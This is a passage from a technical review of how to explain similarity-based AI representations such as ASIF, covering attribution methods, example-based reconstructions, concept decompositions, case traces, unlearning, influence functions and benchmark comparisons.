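Moeller and colleagues checked their scores by deleting image patches from most to least important while keeping the caption fixed. If the scores are right, the similarity should fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve. For OpenAI's original CLIP model, the area was 16.33, compared with 20.47 when they deleted patches at random. They also added patches back in order of importance, where a larger area is better, and got 24.43 against the same random baseline of 20.47.

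An improvement of about a fifth over chance is modest, but the simpler alternatives did much worse on image patches. Multiplying patch embeddings directly by word embeddings gave areas of 20.91 and 23.97 in the deletion test, depending on the layer, both worse than deleting patches at random. InteractionLIME, which fits a simple substitute model around each example, matched integrated Jacobians on words but was barely better than chance on patches.

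A picture with missing patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the similarity may fall for that reason alone. Moeller and colleagues therefore also replaced one object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one. In captions generated from templates, the similarity fell in 89.1% of cases and the score linking the changed word to the original object fell in 74.1%. In a small hand-made set, both figures were 95.2%.

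They also tested whether the attributions linked the word for an object to the right part of the image. On about 3,500 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard collection with hand-drawn boxes around objects, the patch with the highest score lay inside the box 79.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the best alternative. For a CLIP model trained on LAION, a public dataset, the figure was 63.3%. The share of positive attribution that fell inside the box averaged 92% for sheep and 7% for snowboards.

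A low figure could mean that the encoder doesn't link the word to the object, or that the attribution method has missed the link. Moeller and colleagues blame the encoder, and their fine-tuning result gives this some support. After they fine-tuned the LAION model on COCO, the figure rose from 63.3% to 83.2% with the attribution method unchanged. About half of the clear failures came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. A stored photograph of a baseball player may well be similar to a new picture because of the field.

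All of these measurements compare captions with images, whereas a coordinate in a relative representation compares an image with an image or a text with a text. The same formula works for two images, but Moeller and colleagues show only individual examples. They also apply the method to the second-to-last layer, where each patch's vector already contains information from other patches, so a highlighted patch may reflect something elsewhere in the picture.

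### A text model with a known answer

In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) built a text task with a known correct explanation. They trained a network based on BERT, a widely used language model, to score two sentences by how many nouns they share. The correct explanation links each shared noun to its copy in the other sentence and gives no weight to anything else.

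They used cosine similarity to compare each method's table with this ideal table. BiLRP scored 0.81, a version that uses raw second derivatives scored 0.62, and comparing the word embeddings directly scored 0.67. The direct comparison linked identical words of every kind, including words the network had learned to ignore. A reader who didn't know the rule would probably have found that explanation convincing.

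The test assumes that the network follows the rule. It mostly did, since its scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts on new sentences, but some of BiLRP's apparent errors may be the network's own. Matching identical nouns is also far simpler than whatever makes two photographs of buildings similar.

In ordinary similarity models, BiLRP found links that are hard to guess from the sentences. Vasileiou and Eberle examined one BERT model whose similarity scores had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with human ratings on a standard benchmark. The pairs that raised its scores most included nouns in one sentence and the marker that the system adds to the end of the other. A user comparing two such sentences would look for a shared topic, but part of the similarity came from that marker.

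For the victory bus, a table of patch pairs could show whether the crowd or the buildings matter. It would help less with the stone arch, which matches the steel arch in shape and the quarry face in material, because its shape and material occupy the same patches. Highlighting those patches shows where the match is, but a person still has to guess which property matches.

### Rebuilding an embedding from examples

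SimplEx, a method that Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) present in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, looks for a mixture of stored examples that reproduces the input's embedding. The user chooses a corpus of examples, which need not come from the training data. If $h$ is the input's embedding and $h^c$ the embedding of example $c$, SimplEx finds the weights that bring

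$$\hat h = \sum_c w^c h^c, \qquad w^c \ge 0, \quad \sum_c w^c = 1,$$

as close as possible to $h$. The remaining distance between $h$ and $\hat h$ is the corpus residual, which shows how much of the embedding the examples fail to reproduce.

These weights are quite different from similarities. Take the quarry face at (0.28, 0.96) and the three stored photographs from the earlier example, $a = (0.8, 0.6)$, $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = (0, 1)$.

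| Stored photograph | Similarity to quarry face | Weight in the mixture | Weight without $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (stone arch) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 |
| $b$ | 0.94 | 0.44 | – |
| $c$ (bare rock) | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Corpus residual | – | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Photograph $a$ has a similarity of 0.80 but a weight of zero, because $b$ and $c$ already give a better fit without it. If $b$ is removed, the weight of $a$ rises to 0.30 while its similarity stays the same, because a similarity depends only on the two items compared and a weight also depends on the other examples. For the steel arch at (1, 0), all the weight goes to $a$, but the residual is 0.63. This residual, which a raw list of similarities doesn't provide, indicates that the corpus contains nothing much like the arch.

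Crabbé and colleagues tested the mixtures on a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, with a corpus of 100 patients, and on one that recognises handwritten digits, with a corpus of 1,000 images. Mixtures of about five examples were enough to reproduce both the embeddings and the outputs almost perfectly. Averages of the nearest neighbours did worse, and adding more neighbours made them less accurate, because an average cannot give an irrelevant neighbour zero weight.

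SimplEx also scores how much each feature of a stored example matters. It uses integrated Jacobians to measure how each feature moves the example's embedding away from a baseline, and keeps the part of that movement directed towards the new input. Crabbé and colleagues blackened the highest-scoring pixels in a corpus of 500 digits and measured how much the residual grew. When they blackened few pixels, the residual grew more than when a standard one-input method chose the pixels, but with many pixels the two methods were equivalent. The scores cover only the stored example, so a user can see which stroke of a stored digit matters but not which stroke of the new digit it corresponds to.

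The choice of corpus can change the explanation. Crabbé and colleagues used two corpora to explain the cancer network's wrong prediction for one British patient. With a corpus of American patients, the explanation was a reassuring mixture of similar people, all correctly classified. With a corpus of British patients, the example with the most weight was one the network had also misclassified. They also ran a study with ten clinicians on whether such explanations help people.

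The weights carry over from the embedding to the output only if the network's last step is linear, and ASIF's isn't, because it drops coordinates and raises the rest to a power. The mixture also may not be unique. When the corpus has many more examples than the embedding has dimensions, different sets of examples can produce the same $\hat h$, much as different anchor weights can describe the same classifier. Even a unique mixture doesn't show why two items count as similar, since a weight of 0.56 on bare rock could come from the rock's colour or its texture.

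### Splitting the cosine into dimensions

A more direct approach is to find axes that do correspond to properties and split the cosine along them. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) does this with independent component analysis (ICA), which rotates the axes until the values along them are as independent of each other as possible. The paper applies ICA to GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional word embeddings.

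On the axes found by independent component analysis (ICA), the words "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine similarity of 0.485. One axis, whose highest-scoring words concern the spectrum, has the value 0.535 for "ultraviolet" and 0.554 for "light", and their product, 0.296, is 61% of the total. A chemistry axis adds 0.030, and every other axis adds less. Principal component analysis, a more common technique, gives the same total but spreads it thinly over many axes with no obvious meaning. Because the total is the same, the cosine can't be used to choose between the two breakdowns. The argument for ICA is that its axes are easier to name, which Yamagiwa and colleagues support with a test of how clearly an unrelated word stands out from an axis's top five words. They also found more than 100 matching axes across GloVe and four language models, which would be unlikely if the axes were artifacts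 of ICA.

Some of the axes give less clear results. "Light" scores 0.230 on an axis about boxing, presumably because of weight classes such as light heavyweight. A significance test identifies chemistry as an axis that "ultraviolet" and "light" share, although "light" doesn't score significantly on it by itself.

A more basic problem is that ICA centres and whitens the embeddings before rotating the axes. Both steps change the cosines, so the 0.485 that the axes explain is the similarity of the transformed embeddings, not the original ones. A designer who wanted to explain a relative representation exactly in this way would have to whiten the embeddings before computing any similarities.

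In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) leave the original similarity unchanged. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few learned directions, and treat each direction as a concept. To measure how much a concept contributes to the similarity between two images, they remove it from one embedding and record the drop in similarity, do the same with the other embedding, and add the two drops.

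For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, the most important of 1,500 concepts was one that responds to stripes. Others seemed to concern necklines and curves, and one appeared to be the contrast between a garment and its background. A coordinate of 0.8 doesn't show which features made two items similar. A shop would want to know about the background concept and remove it.

Roberts and colleagues tested the importances by using them to predict the similarity with a linear regression. Averaged over six image networks, the predictions explained 94% of the variance in cosine similarity, compared with 88% for the next-best method. A high score shows that the concepts capture most of the similarity, but not whether "stripes" is the right name for one of them. The paper proves that if the concepts reconstruct the embeddings exactly and the similarity is a dot product, the importances always add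 up to twice the similarity. This holds whatever the concepts are, even if they are the embedding's original, meaningless axes.

Roberts and colleagues ran a better test on collages of four small pictures, where they knew which objects were present. Removing a concept that two collages shared lowered their cosine similarity in 91% to 95% of pairs. The altered embeddings also stayed closer to normal ones than the embeddings of collages with a quarter blacked out did, which partly answers the objection to deletion tests. But the collages used only one picture for each of ten classes, so the test can't show whether the method separates properties within an object, such as shape and material. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that concepts may not combine linearly and that sparse autoencoders can be unstable.

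Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) start from the similarities alone in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*. Their method takes a table $S$ of similarities between items and looks for a much narrower table $W$, with no negative entries, such that

$$S \approx W W^\top.$$

Each row of $W$ describes an item by its weights on a few dimensions, and the similarity of two items is the sum of the products of their weights on each dimension. Rotating $W$ would give the same similarities, but most rotations would make some entries negative. Requiring nonnegative entries therefore makes the choice of dimensions much less arbitrary.

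In simulations with known dimensions, the method recovered them well when each item belonged to only a few, and less well as the dimensions became more diffuse and overlapping. It also estimated the number of dimensions more accurately than two standard techniques. In a CLIP model's embeddings of 1,854 object photographs, it found 40 dimensions, including colour and whether something is alive, which together accounted for 88% of the variance in the similarities. Over 30 runs from random starting points, the reliability of the dimensions was 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

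Reliability is necessary, but the method could repeatedly find the same dimensions even if the encoder doesn't use them. The true dimensions are known only in the simulations. Mahner and colleagues warn that if the method is allowed too many dimensions, the extra ones can fit noise and still look meaningful.

The CLIP result also uses a different similarity measure, because the method can't handle negative numbers. Mahner and colleagues replaced the cosine with a measure that shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two embeddings grows. For embeddings of length 1, it ranks pairs in the same order as the cosine, but the values differ, and the dimensions may differ too. Their largest dataset had 9,841 items, while ASIF's 1.6 million stored images form about 1.28 trillion pairs, so anyone applying the method to ASIF would have to use a sample.

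### Where the names come from

In all three methods, a person has to supply the name by looking at examples and deciding what they have in common. Yamagiwa and colleagues read an axis's top words, Roberts and colleagues look at the image patches that activate a concept most, and Mahner and colleagues look at the items with the largest weights. A user interprets the photograph behind a coordinate in the same way.

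Several examples are better evidence than the single photograph of the victory bus. If the top ten images for a dimension all show crowds but differ in buildings and lighting, crowds are a much better guess at what the dimension represents. But this is still a guess, and the ten images, like Goodman's three discs, might have no single property in common.

Opitz and colleagues conclude that no existing method for explaining similarity is guaranteed to reflect what the model does, and they suggest treating each method as a separate piece of evidence. For example, they note that several studies using different methods have all found that text similarity models pay too little attention to words like "not". Applying this approach to a single coordinate would mean checking whether the patch pairs and the concepts indicate the same reason for the similarity, which none of these papers does.

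The best evidence for a named property therefore comes from methods that don't need a relative representation. Independent components and concept vectors work directly on an embedding. A user who trusts the stripes concept can measure its strength in a new picture from the encoder's embedding, without storing captioned photographs or comparing the picture with them.

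## Published case traces: following a prediction back to stored pairs

Unlike attribution methods, which break a single similarity into parts, a trace takes the similarities as they are and lists the stored pairs through which they produced an answer. *ASIF* contains three traces, one for a photograph of a triumphal arch and two for satellite images, and relies on them for much of its case for interpretability.

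### The arch and the football team

Norelli and colleagues traced how their system labels a photograph of a triumphal arch, an example they describe as simple and not cherry-picked. They kept only 23 coordinates "for simplicity". The model whose accuracy they report keeps 800, so a trace of that model would be about 35 times as long.

The closest stored picture, with a similarity of 0.97, has a caption naming the Arch of Titus in Rome. The second closest, at 0.91, has a caption describing AC Milan's players celebrating a championship on a bus. The paper calls this pair broken, presumably because the caption doesn't fit the picture. Most of the other pictures show triumphal arches, but those towards the end of the list are looser matches, such as a watercolour of the Brandenburg Gate (0.77) and an Egyptian temple (0.65).

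Of these 23 pairs, 16 also have a nonzero coordinate for the caption "a photo of a triumphal arch" and so add to its score. Only two add to a rival caption's score, a damaged mosque in Damascus and an arch in Palmyra. The answer doesn't depend on a single photograph. With the eighth power used in the tested model, the closest pair supplies about 17% of the winning caption's total, and no other pair supplies more than about 13%.

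The football pair has a zero for both captions, so it adds nothing to either score. It makes up about 12% of the squared length of the picture's vector, so deleting it would raise both scores by the same factor, about 7%, and leave their order unchanged. (The picture that moves up into 23rd place could make a small difference.) The paper presents this pair as an example of what a user should remove. Removing it is sensible, since it might spoil some other prediction, but it did no harm to this one, which shows that a trace can turn up a faulty pair that had no effect on the answer.

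### The satellite images

The other two traces come from EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 satellite images in ten classes. ASIF classified only 29.4% of them correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Norelli and colleagues examined one correct and one incorrect answer by plotting the stored pairs that contributed to each. Many of the closest stored pictures were not satellite images, and some had misleading captions. For example, a map of a drainage network was captioned as a satellite image of a canal or river, when Norelli and colleagues would have expected an urban area.

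The traces suggest that the collection had too few satellite images. To fix this, Norelli and colleagues added 100 randomly chosen EuroSAT images, each captioned "a satellite image of" followed by its class. These made up about 0.006% of the enlarged collection. Accuracy on the other 26,900 EuroSAT images rose to about 82%, with no retraining.

This is the paper's best evidence that traces are useful, because Norelli and colleagues diagnosed a problem, made a change and measured the result. The result supports only part of the diagnosis. They didn't delete the misleading pairs separately, so we don't know how much those pairs had lowered accuracy. The new pairs also gave the system about ten labelled examples per class, which made the task much easier. The paper compares the result with CLIP's 54.1% on the same images, but CLIP used no such examples. Someone who saw only the 29.4% accuracy,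 without the traces, might well have tried adding satellite images anyway.

Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, made similar edits to a simpler system, which labels a picture by a vote among its nearest stored images. They added 64 new classes to a memory of ImageNet's training pictures. The system was about 87% accurate on the new classes, and its accuracy on ImageNet changed by no more than 0.04 percentage points.

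They also used traces in bulk, comparing every stored picture with all the others and counting how often each one contributed to a wrong label. Removing the pictures that did so most often improved ImageNet accuracy, which was 83% to 84%, by at most 0.1 points. Giving them less weight instead improved it by 0.3 to 0.5 points. These small gains are consistent with the football pair, since many examples that look bad in a trace may not lower accuracy much.

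### Can the other pairs be ignored?

*ASIF* claims that any entry outside the arch picture's list of 23 can be replaced, provided no new image is closer to the picture. This is true if only the images change, but each entry also has a caption, and each candidate caption has its own list of nearest stored captions.

The earlier four-pair example, with $k = 3$, shows how this can matter. The new picture's list contains the arch, the bridge and the victory bus, but not the dog. Suppose someone replaces the dog pair with the ground plan of a triumphal arch and a matching caption. The plan looks no more like the picture than the dog did (0.1), but its caption has a similarity of 0.95 to caption A ("triumphal arch") and the same similarity to caption B ("bus") as the dog's caption.

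The picture's vector doesn't change, but caption A's three largest similarities are now 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5. Squaring them gives 0.90, 0.64 and 0.25, so the length of the caption's vector grows from 0.69 to 1.13. After rescaling to length 1, its coordinates for the arch and the bridge are smaller than before. Caption A's score falls from 0.84 to 0.49 while caption B's stays at 0.63, so the system now labels the arch as a bus. The stored pair that caused this change is not in the picture's list.

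The published arch trace has the same gap. If each caption also keeps 23 coordinates, seven of the winning caption's coordinates and 21 of the rival's belong to pairs missing from the figure. Those coordinates add nothing to the sum of products, but they help determine the length by which ASIF divides that sum, so a reader can't recompute either score from the trace.

The satellite plots have a similar problem. The area of each mark is proportional to the product of its image and text similarities, and according to the paper, the class with the largest total area wins. In the ground-plan example, caption A has the larger total, but caption B has the higher score. A complete trace would include each caption's own list, or at least the length of its vector before rescaling. This would take little extra work, since ASIF already computes both.

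### What a pair contributes and what deleting it changes

Even a complete trace doesn't predict the effect of deleting a pair. The table compares the trace with the effect of deletion for the original four-pair example, in which caption A scores 0.84 and caption B scores 0.63.

| Stored pair | Contribution to A | Change in A if deleted | Contribution to B | Change in B if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
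| Arch | 0.69 | −0.22 | 0.02 | +0.28 |
| Bridge | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.03 | +0.01 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Victory bus | 0.03 | +0.16 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

Deleting the victory bus lowers caption B's score only from 0.63 to about 0.62, even though the bus supplied 0.58 of the original score. B's remaining coordinates are tiny (0.01 for the arch, 0.04 for the bridge and 0.0025 for the dog), but rescaling them to length 1 multiplies them by about 24, compared with about 2 before the deletion. The word "bus" now gets nearly the same score as before from its faint resemblance to the captions of an arch and a bridge.

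Removing the bus pair raises caption A's score to about 1.00, even though the pair had contributed a little to that score. The picture resembled the bus photograph much more than caption A resembled the bus caption, so removing the pair eliminates the main difference between the two vectors.

The trace predicts the gap between the captions better. The bus contributes more to B than to A, so deleting it should shift the gap toward A, and it does. But subtracting the contributions predicts a gap of 0.77, while the actual gap is 0.38. In this example, the contributions predict the right direction for every pair but the wrong size.

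In a collection of 1.6 million pairs, one deletion will usually matter much less than it does with four, especially as the next nearest pair takes the empty place. Still, real data show a similar difference between contribution and deletion. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, trained a linear classifier to tell a gorilla's sex from the embeddings of a network that recognises individual gorillas. They split each prediction into contributions from the training images, which for image $i$ and input $x$ are

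$$\tau_i(x) = \lambda_i\, x_i^\top x.$$

Each contribution is a dot product with a stored example, multiplied by a learned weight $\lambda_i$. Blackbacks, which are maturing males and can look like adult females, were four times as common among the images with the largest contributions as in the training data. Nolting and colleagues then removed all the images of one gorilla at a time, refitting the classifier after each removal.

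They measured how removing each gorilla changed AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random male above a random female. AUROC was as high as 0.91, and no single removal changed it by more than 0.016. The gorillas with the largest contributions also tended to change AUROC the most when removed, but removing some of them improved it. The contributions therefore helped identify which animals mattered, but didn't show whether they helped or hurt the classifier.

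An ASIF model has nothing to refit after a deletion, so anyone can compute the exact effect by leaving the pair out, letting the next nearest pairs move up and scoring the captions again. Repeating this for all 800 pairs on the picture's list would give a column like those in the table.

Deleting one pair at a time can still mislead when several pairs show the same thing. The published arch trace includes three pairs whose captions name the Arch of Titus. Deleting one leaves the other two, so testing whether the prediction depends on that monument would require deleting all three together. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with trained networks, where the most influential examples often form clusters.

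### What the encoders learned beforehand

None of these edits changes the encoders, which *ASIF* treats as a strength. It argues that if the stored captions were uninformative file names, even the best encoders couldn't recognise the arch, so the pairs alone determine what an input means. It concludes that by changing the pairs "we have full control over the model's output". Norelli therefore describes the encoders as mere sensors.

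The paper's appendix shows that the choice of image encoder greatly affects accuracy. Norelli and colleagues kept the pairs and the text encoder the same and swapped one image encoder for another of almost the same size. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 63.3% on CIFAR-100 and fell from 81.5% to 71.5% on Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds. One encoder was trained on the standard ImageNet collection and the other on a larger version of it. They suggest that the features useful for CIFAR overlap less with those learned from the standard collection. The training methods may also have differed, so the data may not fully explain the results.

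"Triumphal arch" is one of ImageNet's labels, and the more accurate of ASIF's two main image encoders learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs. That is probably part of why the encoder places pictures of arches so close together. The text encoder learned from more than a billion sentences. A trace covers only the 1.6 million stored pairs, so none of these photographs or sentences can appear in it.

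Deleting a stored pair removes all of its influence only if neither encoder learned from the same material. If the owner of an ImageNet photograph withdraws permission, deleting pairs won't remove what an encoder learned from that photograph. *ASIF* recommends using encoders trained on established datasets that don't change, but this avoids the problem only if nobody ever needs to remove anything from those datasets. Geirhos and colleagues claim perfect removal for images held only in their system's memory, but say that removal remains hard when the encoder has learned from the data.

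Machine unlearning methods are designed to remove the influence of training data from a model, such as an encoder, without retraining it from scratch. In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) compared several of these methods on a network that had to forget 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One method, COLA, reduced accuracy on those classes to zero. But it scored 0.87 on a measure of how much information about the classes remained in the network's internal layers, where the original network scores 1 and a network retrained without the classes scores 0.

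In cases like this, the forgetting happens mostly in the final classifier. ASIF uses the encoder's embedding without that classifier, so its coordinates might hardly change afterward. Lee and colleagues propose a method that works on several layers at once and scores 0.05, but it lowers test accuracy on the remaining classes from 76.5% to 73.8%. An owner who wants to be sure would have to ask for the encoder to be retrained and every stored embedding recomputed.

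### Similarity and influence on training

A user might also want to know which of the encoder's own training images led it to give the new picture and the Arch of Titus a similarity of 0.97. This is a problem of training-data attribution. The most direct approach is to remove one training image, retrain the network and see how the similarity changes. Testing all 1.28 million ImageNet images this way would take one training run for each.

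Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. In the form that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) give in *Under the Influence*, the influence of a training example $z$ on a query $z'$ is

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where $L$ is the model's loss, or error. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the loss on $z$ responds to small changes in the network's weights. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss, and its inverse turns that gradient into an estimate of how the weights would move if $z$ were missing. The remaining factor, $\nabla L(z')$, converts this movement into a change in the loss on the query. A large positive value means that the model would do worse on the query without $z$.

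The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. The effect it estimates is also unstable, because two training runs on the same data can give different networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines influence as a change in the distribution of outcomes over many runs. It shows that influence functions follow from this definition without the usual requirement that the loss be convex, or bowl-shaped. ASIF doesn't have this instability, because deleting a stored pair always gives the same result when the encoders are fixed.

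One might hope that similarity could serve as a cheap substitute for influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, work out what question similarity does answer. Suppose a linear layer with weights $w$ reads the embedding $\phi(q)$ of a query and outputs $w \cdot \phi(q)$. One small training step that raises the output for a stored example $x_k$, whatever its label, changes the weights to $w + \eta\,\phi(x_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The output for the query then changes by

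$$\eta\; \phi(q) \cdot \phi(x_k),$$

which is the dot product of the two embeddings, multiplied by a constant. So similarity is an exact measure of influence for one small step in a final layer, with the encoder frozen. It tells us nothing about how the encoder would differ if it had never seen the example.

Li and colleagues also show that better approximations won't make all such measures agree. In a simple classifier of clothing pictures, they computed the effects of removing each training example and of giving it extra weight. The two effects ranked the examples differently, even though both were computed exactly. Which examples count as influential therefore depends on the change being measured.

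In large language models, similarity and influence rankings agree very little. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven base models and five tasks. Rankings based on embedding similarity had a negligible correlation with rankings based on gradients, which influence functions use. But the correlation between ordinary gradient methods and a version that corrects for curvature was also negligible, so similarity alone doesn't explain the low agreement. For pairs of documents, the preferences of these two gradient-based methods did predict each other well, while those of similarity and gradients did not. Schoenegger and Roth advise against substituting one type of method for another.

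Similarity may be a better guide to influence in image classifiers. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reports that the most influential training images often resemble the test image, both for handwritten digits and for photographs of food. However, the paper shows only selected examples, and it doesn't show how many equally similar images had little influence.

An influential example isn't always easier to interpret than a similar one. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, so that they knew where the model had learned it. They then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. The examples with high influence were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the fact or pattern. The researchers also cite earlier work in which keyword search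 was better than an influence method at finding documents that support a fact. Similarity may be the better tool for finding where a fact is written down.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model designed to be interpretable. It can retrieve training texts that resemble its output, but under the heading "Similarity not causation", they make no claim that those texts influenced the output. A stronger claim is possible for ASIF's stored pairs, because they enter the calculation and anyone can test the effect of deleting them. ASIF can't even list similar examples from the images and sentences used to train its encoders unless someone stores those too.

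## Benchmark results: accuracy, number of dimensions and proxy scores for interpretability

Requiring every number in a representation to be a similarity to a stored example may make the representation less accurate. Researchers usually measure this loss of accuracy by comparing benchmark scores. The gain in interpretability is harder to quantify, though a few researchers working on text have tried.

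### ASIF and CLIP

The main test in *ASIF* was zero-shot classification, in which a system picks a label for a photograph without training on labelled examples for that task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. LiT, a relative of CLIP, keeps a trained image encoder fixed and trains only a text encoder to match it.

| System | Captioned images | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
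| CLIP | 400 million | 68.6 | 68.7 | 88.9 |
| CLIP | 15 million | 31.3 | – | – |
| LiT | 10 million | 66.9 | – | – |
| ASIF, image encoder trained with labels | 1.6 million | 60.9 | 50.2 | 81.5 |
| ASIF, image encoder trained without labels | 1.6 million | 53.0 | 46.5 | 74.7 |

ASIF, which involves no training of its own, came within 8 points of CLIP on ImageNet with 1/250 of the captioned images. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 18.5 points. These were surprisingly good results in 2023 for a method without training, but the 1/250 figure excludes the large collections of separate pictures and sentences on which ASIF's encoders had already been trained.

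The 60.9% is also not a zero-shot result in the usual sense, because this image encoder learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs and could already separate the 1,000 classes in the test. ASIF only had to connect those classes with words, using web captions. With the encoder trained on a larger version of ImageNet, accuracy on the standard test was 55.4%.

The 53.0% is the fairer figure because that encoder was trained without labels. It is also a smaller network, as Maiorca points out, so the difference of 7.9 points doesn't measure the effect of the labels alone.

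Norelli and colleagues also used labelled ImageNet photographs to choose $k$ and $p$, but this seems to matter less. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 points on Pets when they chose the settings on each of those datasets instead.

ASIF's accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily with more image-caption pairs. It reached 18% with 10,000 pairs and was still rising at 1.6 million. According to the paper, CLIP and LiT remain better when captioned images are plentiful and the cost of training doesn't matter.

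### Later ways of joining frozen encoders

Most later methods also keep the two encoders frozen, but fit a small mapping between them instead of consulting stored pairs. *CSA* (Li, Chinchali and Topcu, 2024) uses canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in the image space and the text space along which paired items have strongly correlated values. It keeps the most strongly correlated directions and gives them more weight in the comparison. The paper reports that CSA beat ASIF on every task and improved on the previous best method for joining separate encoders by 18% on ImageNet with the same amount of data.

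All such methods have low accuracy on ImageNet when they use few pairs. In *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You*, Gröger, Wen and colleagues (2025) used 80,000 captioned photographs from COCO. A simple linear mapping reached 9.9%, and CSA reached 23.2%. The best version reached 26.8% by combining CSA with a better choice of layers and a penalty for changing which items are neighbours. They also found that adding a few labelled examples per class closed most of the gap to models trained on hundreds of millions of pairs. Similarly, 100 satellite images greatly improved ASIF's accuracy on EuroSAT.

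With many pairs, a trained mapping can match CLIP. In *Harnessing Frozen Unimodal Encoders for Flexible Multimodal Alignment*, Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2025) trained small networks called projectors on 20 million pairs and reached 76.3% accuracy on ImageNet. A large CLIP model from OpenAI, trained on 400 million pairs, scored 75.3%. Their result comes partly from selecting captioned images to cover the concepts in 14 existing datasets, including ImageNet. When they instead drew pairs at random from a web collection, accuracy improved only slowly as the number of pairs grew.

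None of these mappings keeps the link between a coordinate and a stored pair, so the numbers in the shared space have no more assigned meaning than those in CLIP. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by keeping the link requires comparing methods with the same encoders and pairs. *ReLATE* (Kim, Hong and Park, 2026) did this with 82,783 COCO photographs and their captions. It compared its own method, which learns its anchors in training, with fixed anchors processed as in ASIF. In the table, classification is the average accuracy on five datasets, and retrieval is the share of searches, from picture to caption or the reverse, in which the first result was correct.

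| Method | Coordinates | Classification | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchors, a sample of the pairs | 512 | 29.0 | 3.9 |
| Fixed anchors, all the pairs | 82,783 | 43.9 | 17.1 |
| CSA | 512 | 33.4 | 30.1 |
| Trained projectors (Maniparambil and colleagues) | 512 | 47.7 | 47.5 |
| Learned anchors (ReLATE) | 512 | 51.2 | 59.2 |

With all the pairs as anchors, the readable version trails the trained projectors by about 4 points in classification and 30 in retrieval. Kim and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger in retrieval because a class label names one thing, while a caption often mentions several, and finding the right caption among thousands of similar ones requires evidence about each thing mentioned. A fixed anchor stands for a whole photograph, so a similarity to it can't separate a dog in the picture from an armchair.

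The fixed anchors did better than CSA in classification, contrary to the CSA paper's results. The ranking evidently depends on the encoders and the data. CSA was also limited here to 512 directions, while the fixed anchors had 82,783.

Kim and colleagues also tried the 512 fixed anchors without ASIF's processing, and classification accuracy fell from 29.0% to 9.8%. With so few anchors, the processing kept all 512 similarities instead of dropping the weaker ones, so the gain must come from its other steps, which set negative similarities to zero, raise the rest to the eighth power and rescale the vector. Norelli and colleagues had found raising similarities to a power merely helpful, but it seems to matter more when nothing else suppresses the weak ones.

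### LDIR and its 500 anchor texts

Text search uses only one encoder, so researchers can measure the loss in accuracy more directly by testing the same encoder with and without anchors. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) describes each text by its cosine similarity to 200 or 500 anchor texts, taken from a corpus of about 6.8 million sentences. It keeps every similarity, without sparsifying them or raising them to a power.

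Wang and colleagues choose the anchors by farthest-point sampling, which starts with one text and repeatedly adds the text farthest from its nearest chosen text. In the earlier photograph example, if the first anchor is the bare rock at (0, 1), the second is the steel arch at (1, 0), because its similarity to the rock is 0. The stone arch comes before the quarry face because its highest similarity to a chosen photograph is 0.80, whereas the quarry face has a similarity of 0.96 to the rock and would add little.

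Always choosing the most distant text as the next anchor worked better than random sampling when there were few anchors, but the two were about equal at 800. Using the centres of clusters was worse than either, apparently because the centres were too similar to one another. Short and medium-length anchors worked better than texts of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the improvement from adding anchors came with the first 200. The most distant texts also tend to be unusual, which may make them harder for a reader to interpret, but the experiments measure only accuracy.

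The table compares three encoders with their 500-anchor versions. The similarity score is the rank correlation between the cosines between sentences and human ratings, multiplied by 100 and averaged over seven datasets. The retrieval score, also out of 100, is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Encoder | Similarity, original | Similarity, 500 anchors | Retrieval, original | Retrieval, 500 anchors |
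|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | 85.93 | 82.82 | 56.19 | 46.68 |
| ModernBERT | 85.07 | 79.49 | 50.75 | 35.84 |
| Sentence-BERT | 80.02 | 78.55 | 48.31 | 43.24 |

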